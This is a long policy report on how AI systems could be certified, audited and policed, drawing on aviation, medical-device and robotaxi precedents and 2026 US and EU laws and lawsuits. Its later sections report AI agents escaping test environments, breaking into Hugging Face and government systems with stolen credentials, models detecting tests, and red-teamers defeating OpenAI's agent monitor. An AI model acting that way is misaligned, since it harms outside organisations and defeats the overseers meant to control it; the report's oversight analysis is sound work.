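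Most proposals for government approval take American drug regulation as their model. A company with a new drug first asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it on people. The company runs and pays for the trials, then applies for approval, for a fee of more than $4 million. It submits the patient data as well as its own conclusions, and FDA scientists reanalyse the data, usually within a year. If they find the evidence inadequate, the agency sends the company a list of deficiencies, which it must deal with before it can sell the drug.

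Because the FDA can refuse to approve a drug, companies pay for large controlled trials that few would run otherwise. A similar agency for AI would give developers a reason to produce better evidence than results from tests that their models can recognise as tests.

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that FDA-style approval fits AI badly in several ways. A drug is a particular molecule, whereas the AI product could be the model, the model with its tools, or the finished application. One company may train the model, another adapt it and a third put it to use, so it is unclear who should apply for approval. The agency would have to weigh harms whose probabilities nobody knows. Harm from an AI system can also spread to people who never used it, while a drug mostly endangers the people who take it.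 Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they expect regulators to need better tests and experience with other rules first.

*Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable. It proposes requiring approval for only the largest AI projects, once before a large training run and again before deployment. The earlier decision would help with cases like the attack on Hugging Face, which began during testing. The scheme's supporters still want several other measures in place before an agency starts refusing models.

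An approval agency also has a reason to be too cautious. The public will blame it for a dangerous product it approved, but will rarely hear about people who would have benefited from one it delayed.

### Private bodies with a government licence

The EU leaves many product checks to notified bodies, which are mostly private companies that a national authority has judged competent and independent. A manufacturer chooses one, pays it and submits technical documents. The notified body reviews them, audits the manufacturer's quality system and, if satisfied, issues a certificate. Without a required certificate, the manufacturer cannot legally sell the product in the EU, but it can correct the faults and reapply, or try another notified body.

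This freedom to choose can reward lenient certifiers. In 2012, journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* posed as the makers of a fictitious hip implant, modelled on devices that had poisoned patients with metal debris. They found notified bodies willing to help it onto the market.

The AI Act makes limited use of notified bodies. Providers of most high-risk systems on its list, including recruitment software, assess their own systems. A notified body must assess certain biometric systems, such as face recognition, if the provider has not fully followed harmonised standards. A notified body also assesses AI inside products that already need outside review, such as many medical devices. It can examine the training data and run its own tests, and if other methods are not enough, it can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters. If the training data are at fault, the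 provider has to retrain the system before applying again. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, which need no certificate before release.

Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield suggested a more ambitious arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Developers would buy regulatory services from one of several competing private regulators. The government would license these regulators and set the outcomes they must achieve, but let them choose their methods. A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), gives the example of banking, where a government could set targets for consumers' access to credit.

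A government might allow AI purchasing agents no more than €100 in unauthorised payments per €1 million spent. One licensed regulator might require a manager to approve every large payment, and another might install its own monitor. Developers would choose whichever suited them. After a year, the government would check the losses among each regulator's clients and withdraw the licence of any whose clients had exceeded the limit. Regulators could therefore compete on price and convenience, but would lose their licences if they were too lenient.

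A government can judge regulators by outcomes only if it can measure those outcomes. Unauthorised payments appear in the accounts within a year, but no government can observe whether the yearly risk of losing control of AI is one in 100 million or one in 1,000. A careless regulator and a careful one could have identical records until a disaster happened. For such risks, the government would have to judge the regulators' methods itself, and would need much of the expertise of an approval agency to do so.

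### Periodic audits

In the third arrangement, the developer hires an auditor instead of applying to anyone for approval. The auditor examines the developer's records and reports on whether it has followed the law and its own policies. Saparning says that audits produce "reports, not licenses". A bad report can lead to a fine or public embarrassment, but the developer can continue to sell its models.

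An audit covers the organisation behind the models, so it has the practical advantage of not delaying each release. The new American laws have mostly taken this approach. Neither those laws nor the voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House lets an auditor block a release.

| Measure | Is an audit compulsory? | Who receives the findings? | Can the auditor block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
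| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 for large developers | The developer, then the state and the public, with redactions | No |
| California SB 813 | No | The law does not require publication | No |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register from 2029 | The audited company | No |
| White House Accord | No, the companies promise one | A committee of the company's board | No |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July, the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the law's official text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other,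 and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's main safety section, which requires developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If a developer breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum first fine is less than one day's revenue, which is about $1.4 million. The timing of audits is also a weakness, because a developer could release a model soon after one audit and replace it before the next.

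Another part of the Illinois law looks more like a licence. From 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. But the statement only has to identify the company's owners, offices and contacts, and failing to file it costs $1,000 a day.

California's governor signed two laws on 9 September that CIO Dive describes as a framework for third-party evaluation. SB 813 requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states explicitly that developers do not have to hire one to deploy a system.

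The bill was originally stronger. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks its versions, designated private bodies would have certified models and withdrawn certificates from those that fell short. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, a protection the law firm Pillsbury called a "certification shield". A developer that lost its certificate would have lost this protection but could still have sold its model. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

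California's other law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. From 2029 they must register before auditing a company's compliance with state AI law, and the state can remove them for misconduct. They may not audit their own work, and their report must list any gaps in the evidence or access they had. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that an earlier draft prohibited auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only prohibits individual auditors from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit, so an auditor could join the company the day after the audit ends.

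The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. According to the main clauses, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and ensures the company fixes any problems. The auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended, but the text sets no level of risk that the controls must achieve. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the approach as corporate self-policing.

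A June executive order comes closer to approval before release, because it asks companies to let the government examine advanced models for a month beforehand, though participation is voluntary. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft had asked for 90 days. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release the review framework, which was not yet public, so outsiders could not judge how thorough the reviews were.

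### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training and talk to the people who built it, whereas outside testers usually receive a model when it is nearly finished and have to test it by a deadline.

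In early 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) says the four companies gave METR more non-public information and more editorial independence than evaluators had received in earlier projects. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which they run without the company's permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop.

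Since the promises, METR has published several pieces of work with the two companies. On 20 October and 5 November it released reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August Risk Report, one on misalignment and one on automated research. On 22 October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

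In the OpenAI project, two outsiders found weaknesses within three weeks, which shows how useful access can be. But "embedded" suggests a continuous presence, which is more than a three-week project or reviews of a company's report. The evaluators also depend on the companies' permission. An embedded evaluator could stop a release only if the company gave up that decision by contract or a law took it away.

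### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On each flight, one faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017 but had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, who were supposed to represent the FAA but were selected and paid by Boeing. According to the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

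Boeing made MCAS, the 737 MAX's automated flight-control software, more powerful during development. Engineers first designed it for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then extended it to low speeds and let it move the horizontal tail about four times as far. Key FAA officials did not learn the full extent of the change. A congressional investigation in 2020 cited a Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of responding employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf perceived undue pressure.

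Delegation had practical advantages. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA, and the FAA did not have enough staff to check everything. Flying had also become far safer over decades of similar delegation. Delegation failed when the FAA no longer knew enough to recognise which parts it should check itself.

### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants in Europe with a certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. For years it filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland announced its visits in advance, so PIP could hide the industrial silicone. The auditors examined the quality system and paperwork but did not test the implants. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusually frequent ruptures. By then, roughly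 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the law had not given notified bodies a general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, only a duty to act when evidence suggested that a device might not comply. TÜV Rheinland could therefore carry out the usual checks and still miss what was in the implants. The EU has since required notified bodies to visit medical device makers unannounced at least once every five years and test product samples.

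### Who pays, and what the auditor sees

Boeing paid the employees who checked its aircraft, and PIP paid TÜV Rheinland. In Illinois, AI developers will likewise choose and pay their auditors. The ban on fees that depend on the result removes the crudest form of pressure, but a developer can still switch auditors the following year. So few companies meet the Illinois thresholds that a specialised auditor could lose much of its income if one client left.

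A field experiment in India suggests a remedy. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. They found that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and that the factories polluted less (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

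Illinois could similarly collect the audit fees and assign the auditors itself. Repeating measurements would be harder. An inspector in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again with a second instrument, but much of an AI audit consists of judgements about a company's procedures.

The PIP case also shows why certifiers should examine the product. Illinois auditors are entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, which might include the model, but the law does not require them to test it. An auditor could therefore meet the law's requirements largely by reading documents, as TÜV Rheinland did. The developer can also make auditors work on its premises and restrict their note-taking, which protects trade secrets but makes it harder to reconsider a finding later.

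Apollo Research (2026) warns that, without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it benefits from such access. Its warning is still plausible, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, and an evaluator who sees only their answers is unlikely to notice this.

### Competence and liability

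The 737 MAX shows the danger of a certifier relying on the manufacturer's expertise. An AI agency could face the same problem, because the best AI engineers mostly work for the companies it would have to regulate. *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices with AI by May 2024, but most of these perform a narrow task, such as finding possible tumours in a scan, so approving them is poor preparation for judging a general-purpose agent. The UK AI Security Institute is a more encouraging precedent because it has built a government team capable of testing models like Astra, although it has no power to refuse them approval.

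Private AI auditors have no agreed way to show that they are competent. In a hearing reported by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature because AI auditing had no objective standards, and warned that a registry would produce questionable audits. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared AI audits to the audited accounts on which businesses rely. But accountants share rules for recording a sale, whereas AI auditors have none for deciding whether a safeguard is adequate. The Chamber's objection is a strong reason not to treat an audit as proof of safety, but a weaker reason not to check whether a company has kept its own promises, which an outsider can often do without a settled science of AI safety.

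A certifier also takes more care if mistakes cost it money. PIP went bankrupt, so injured women sued TÜV Rheinland, and years of litigation in French and German courts produced conflicting results. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability or does the assessment itself. SB 315 gives injured people no new right to sue, and its fines apply to developers but not to careless auditors.

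Making auditors fully liable could leave nobody willing to certify. If an auditor charges $2 million and accepts liability for a possible loss of $1 billion, a one-in-500 chance of that loss cancels out the fee, and nobody can show that the chance is lower. A more workable rule would make auditors liable for negligence up to a fixed amount. California's original plan would have done little to improve auditors' incentives, because it protected the developer in court without making the certifier liable for a bad certificate.

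### Updates after approval

A small update can affect how the rest of a system behaves. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967, and Boeing obtained approval for the 737 MAX as a new version of it, so some parts could meet older rules. This saved unnecessary work on parts that had not changed. But the larger engines altered how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate.

AI developers update their products far more often. If an agency took ten months to review a model and a company produced a new one every two months, five of its models would be awaiting approval at any time. The FDA partly solves this problem for medical AI by letting a manufacturer submit a plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. Changes within an approved plan need no new application. The AI Act has a similar exception for systems that continue to learn. Such plans suit an image-reading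 program whose accuracy the maker can remeasure after each update, but not a new general-purpose model with abilities nobody predicted.

Saparning would instead certify a particular deployment, including the model, the actions it may take, the human supervision and the means of shutting it down. The certificate would expire, and the authority could revoke it after a serious incident or if the system's behaviour changed. If the wholesaler gave its purchasing agent access to a second bank account, the wholesaler would need a new decision from the authority, even though the model was the same. This accounts for the way a change in deployment can make an agent dangerous, but it could mean thousands of applications for each model.

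A certifier also has to know that the company is still using the approved version. The certifier can record a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's file that will almost certainly change if anyone alters the file. But a company could keep the approved file for inspection and run another on its servers, much as PIP showed auditors one gel and used another. Even the approved file can behave differently with new instructions, as Astra did in the UK institute's tests. The certifier would need to make unannounced checks on the servers that customers use, and test the model there with its current instructions and tools.

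## What can authorities do about an unsafe system?

A certificate does little good if nobody acts when a system turns out to be unsafe. Before an authority can act, it has to learn of the fault, get access to the evidence and prove that somebody broke a rule. It can then suspend or recall the system, punish the company and decide when the system may be used again.

The European Commission has had the power to take each of these steps since 2 August 2026, when its AI Office began enforcing the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. National authorities police most other AI systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

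| Step | Commission's power over general-purpose models | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of a fault | Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents | Channels opened for complaints and whistleblowers |
| Getting access | Request documents and information | Requests sent since late August |
| Proving a breach | Test the model, or appoint experts to do so | None reported |
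| Stopping the system | Have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | None reported |
| Punishing | Fine up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None reported |
| Allowing a return | Make a developer's promises legally binding | None reported |

### Learning of a fault

The company responsible for an unsafe system, though the obvious source of information, may not know what the system has done. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, starting when they realise that their model was involved. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI says it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

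California's SB 53 also requires developers to report critical incidents, but its category for loss of control covers only incidents that cause death or injury. A break-in that hurts nobody may not have to be reported, unless the model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

A company that knows how its system failed may leave out the worst part when it reports to authorities. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software had mistaken the crash for a side collision, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended before the dragging, and that they learned of the dragging from another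 agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown them the full video.

On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It found that the cars were not safe for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The department did not need to find the fault in the software to reach these findings. Cruise identified the fault two weeks later in a federal recall, which changed how 950 cars would respond to a similar crash.

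### Getting access

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, says the requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq describes them as legally binding.

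Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, describes the office's requests to AI companies. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data, so the EU's often-quoted figure of over 30 requests is a poor measure of its work on safety. The office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were not enough.

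Documents are weak evidence of how a model behaves, so the AI Act also lets the Commission test models itself. The Commission is building its own secure test environments for this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). But a legal right to test a model doesn't guarantee quick access. Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency had to negotiate for months before it could test Anthropic's Mythos model, whose distribution abroad the US government had restricted. Staffing is another limit. The AI Office has about 125 employees, and Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told AFP that this was nowhere near enough (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

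California has had trouble getting access to information too. Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If the lawsuit he has since filed goes ahead, a judge can order OpenAI to hand over more, so the case may produce evidence well before any verdict.

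Congress could also demand answers under oath. The podcast host Rob Wiblin suggests asking OpenAI's staff how a swarm of agents took over one of the company's research clusters. He says OpenAI still hasn't told the full story.

### Proving a breach

Authorities often don't have to prove that a design is unsafe, because they can prove something easier instead. The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the software produced thousands of false matches, and that employees searched an 11-year-old girl because of one. In one five-day period, a single photograph set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops.

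The FTC could act without explaining why the software made these mistakes. It accused Rite Aid of failing to check the software's accuracy, using poor photographs and training its staff badly. In a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the photographs and any algorithms developed from them. The FTC had judged only how Rite Aid used the software, so another retailer could still buy it and use it more carefully.

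The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, came closer to judging a design when it investigated Tesla's Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. NHTSA began the investigation in August 2021, after Teslas hit stationary emergency vehicles, and reviewed 956 crashes. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's warnings and checks might not stop drivers from misusing it. This was a design fault, because a car that let its driver stop paying attention was working as Tesla had built it.

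Establishing the fault took 28 months and hundreds of crashes. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall by sending the cars a software update with stronger warnings, so they stayed on the road. In April 2024, after further crashes, NHTSA opened another investigation into whether the update was enough.

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission can prove a breach by showing that a developer skipped an assessment, but this would be much harder if the developer had made a careful but mistaken one. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

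### Stopping a system and letting it return

Italy's data protection authority stopped a chatbot within days of a data leak. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault exposed some ChatGPT users' payment details, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing data about people in Italy. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, did not check users' ages, and supplied false information about people. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and reopened the service on 28 April, after adding an age check, a clearer privacy notice and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

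Some of these objections concerned ChatGPT's design, but most of the conditions for its return did not. OpenAI said it was technically impossible to correct false statements about people, so the authority accepted a procedure for erasing the data instead. The model still tended to invent facts. In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and OpenAI contested the fine in court.

Withdrawing a model that runs on its developer's servers is technically simple, because the developer can switch off access. It cannot do this for copies of open-weight models on other people's machines. Withdrawal may also disrupt customers' work. If the wholesaler's purchasing agent relied on that model, the staff would have to place every order by hand that afternoon. The Commission could instead require a restriction, such as barring the model from making payments without human approval. Either order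 would apply only to the EU market. A developer could withdraw a model from Europe and keep testing it in California, from where its agents could still reach European computers.

Cruise never got its driverless permits back. It had resumed only supervised driving by December 2024, when General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis after spending more than $10 billion on the company. Losing permission to operate probably hurt Cruise far more than the fines and settlements over its incomplete reports of the accident, which came to about $2.1 million.

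The EU's maximum fine for model developers is much larger. It is 3 per cent of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. But if the Commission caught only one breach in ten, the expected fine would be at most €120 million per breach. A company that gained more than that from releasing a model early could still expect to profit from breaking the rule.

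In California, Bonta is seeking up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a judge counted each of about 80 reported losses of control as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe up to $400,000. Counting every misled customer would make the total far higher. Bonta is also seeking any profits from the alleged misconduct and, more importantly for safety, a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices.

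### Liability for a defective design

People who are harmed can also sue for compensation, whether or not an authority acts. In many American states, someone who sues over a product's design must show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous.

Suppose blocking logins outside an approved list would have cost the provider of the purchasing agent €20,000 a year. Without the block, there is a one-in-ten chance each year of an intrusion causing €500,000 of damage. The expected loss of €50,000 a year exceeds the cost of the block, so a court could find it unreasonable to leave the block out.

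This test works well when a maker has left out a known safeguard, but it is much less useful against the standard model. If every known design for a capable agent carries the same risk, an injured person cannot point to a safer one, and the claim fails where Russell thinks the danger is greatest. American courts can sometimes hold a maker liable without proof of a safer design if a product is very dangerous and has little social value, but a useful AI agent would rarely qualify.

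In California, an injured person can also rely on the state supreme court's 1978 decision in *Barker v. Lull Engineering*. Once they show that a product's design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This resembles Russell's burden of proof, but it applies only after somebody has been hurt.

American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to pursue design-defect claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide. The judge treated the app as a product only where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

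The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software and AI. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect or the law requires, so the claimant doesn't have to describe a better design. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect once the claimant shows one is likely. This presumption should help claimants who cannot examine a model's parameters.

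The directive covers only products that go on the market or into service after it takes effect, and only individuals can claim. They can recover losses from death, injury, and damage to property or data, unless they used the property or data only for work. The supplier whose password the purchasing agent used could not claim, because it is a company. The EU shelved separate rules that would have made it easier to hold AI providers liable for other kinds of harm.

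Product liability generally applies only to products that someone has supplied to others. OpenAI was not selling the experimental agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the lawsuits over the attack rely on other laws.

### What the loss-of-control lawsuits ask for

A public interest law group sued OpenAI on 29 September in the first private lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group claims that OpenAI knew before the hack that its agents were out of control (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*), and it wants a court to prevent another attack. OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

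Two larger cases followed in November. On the 12th, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's law against unfair business practices. They argue in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Irreplaceable Education Fund et al., 2026) that the companies do not understand their own systems and cannot reliably control them. In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) describes the aim as a halt to advanced AI development. Hetzscholdt considers the evidence of systems evading safety controls credible but the claims about existential threats speculative.

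Bonta sued OpenAI four days later under the same law and for public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers a considerable number of people. He argues more narrowly that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He dismisses talk of rogue AI as science fiction and blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

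The non-profits are therefore asking a judge to rule on the design, while Bonta mainly asks for a ruling on how OpenAI tested the system and what the company told the public. Bonta's case looks easier to win, because a judge can hold OpenAI to its own policies and promises. If he wins, a judge can order better monitoring without deciding whether anyone can build a safe agent. OpenAI replies, in the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), that he has singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has found. Used against the non-profits, that reply would support their case, which is that the whole industry has the problem. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

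### Agents that left their tests

Three large developers reported break-ins by their own models during 2026. In June, OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites. The systems they entered included a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. Anthropic found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a security test after finding information online and guessing credentials.

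These incidents varied in seriousness. Google said Gemini had treated the credentials as within the scope of its test, which suggests a mistake about where the test ended. The Hugging Face attack was a sustained operation by agents that had already escaped their test environment. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks.

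Early reporting matters because it gives authorities time to act. OpenAI's agents accessed the Australian data weeks before they attacked Hugging Face, but the public heard about it only in September. An authority that had known in June could have made OpenAI check its test environments before July. But OpenAI could have reported the access early only if it had noticed it, and Bonta alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

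Authorities have so far responded mainly with questions and lawsuits. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were seeking an explanation, and the AI Office and Bonta's office also demanded information. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work voluntarily.

### Does a rule on deployment come too late?

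A rule requiring proof of safety before sale would not have covered the models that attacked Hugging Face, because they were still in testing. On a plain reading, the AI Act has the same weakness, because it excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Benifei and three other members of the European Parliament say this leaves Europeans unprotected. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told AFP that the law applies "starting from the testing phase" if a developer loses control in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute this.

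The Commission has a reasonable argument that the Act applies when a developer tests a new version of a model it already sells, because the developer's duties continue after the original release. The argument is weaker for an experimental model that nobody outside the company has used. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and a break-in does not obviously put a model on the market.

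Rules on deployment are still useful, because a check before release can prevent harm from public use even if it does nothing about accidents in the laboratory. Rite Aid's false matches affected so many people because the company used the software in hundreds of shops. At least eight American states have sued OpenAI over harm that public use of ChatGPT allegedly caused to children and other users.

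Authorities can also act before a system is released. Bonta did not have to show that OpenAI had deployed anything, because California's laws on unfair practices and public nuisance cover a company's tests as well as its products. But these laws mostly take effect after harm has occurred. That may be tolerable for a break-in, since the owner can usually restore the data and change the passwords, but it does not protect against an accident that nobody can undo.

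Authorities therefore also need rules that apply during testing. Bonta complains that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards from experimental models. But banning tests without the usual safeguards would be a mistake, because a tester cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses every request to hack. A better rule would govern the test environment, requiring developers to keep dangerous models off the open internet, monitor them continuously, be able to halt every agent, and report any escape. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses already follow containment rules during research, long before anyone sells a vaccine.

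OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention, so the company could hardly call these requirements impractical. They could still burden universities and small companies, which is a reason to limit them to the most capable models. A developer does not know exactly how capable a new model is before testing it, but it could start with the precautions its previous model needed and strengthen them if the new one did better on hacking tests.

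Containment is also easier to inspect than a model's intentions. An inspector could place a harmless program inside the test environment, have it try to contact an outside server, and measure how long the staff take to notice.

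## How could a rule bind someone who means to break it?

An inspector can plant a test program in a laboratory only if the laboratory lets her in. Fines, recalls and audits work on companies that regulators can find and that have something to lose. Someone who intends to run a dangerous system in secret will not apply for a certificate, and may live in a country that refuses to extradite them.

### Dr. Evil and malware

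Russell calls someone who means to break such a rule "Dr. Evil" in *If We Succeed*. A machine that furthers everybody's preferences won't help him take over the world, so he removes the "safety catch" and deploys a cruder system, which destroys the world even though he only wanted to rule it.

Russell describes the problem of people who deliberately break rules on AI as a hugely magnified version of the malware problem, and he finds no grounds for optimism in attempts to solve that one. He notes that people in novels by Samuel Butler and Frank Herbert resort to banning all intelligent machines. He suggests that if institutions ever get malware under control, they might show how to regulate AI less drastically.

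The main treaty against computer crime, the Budapest Convention of 2001, has about 80 member countries. They must outlaw hacking, preserve evidence for one another and staff a 24-hour contact point. The convention also covers programs designed or adapted mainly for hacking. A general-purpose AI model would probably fall outside that definition, though a version retrained for hacking might not. Russia and China never joined. More than 60 countries have signed a newer UN convention, which needs 40 ratifications to take effect.

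Few offenders face trial. The American think tank Third Way estimated in 2018 that about three in every 1,000 cyber incidents reported to the FBI led to an arrest. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) puts the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 at $20.9 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. Fraud made up 85 per cent of that total, so it is only a loose measure of malware. Ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, accounted for about $32 million, but many victims never tell the police. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $814 million in ransomware payments in 2024.

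Ransomware victims paid 35 per cent less in 2024 than in 2023, and policing probably deserves some of the credit. In February 2024, police from several countries seized the servers of LockBit, then one of the most active gangs. Russell's view of the policing record is therefore slightly too gloomy, but a fall of a third would not be enough against Dr. Evil, who means to deploy a world-threatening system. Even if authorities stopped 99 per cent of such attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeded would be about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

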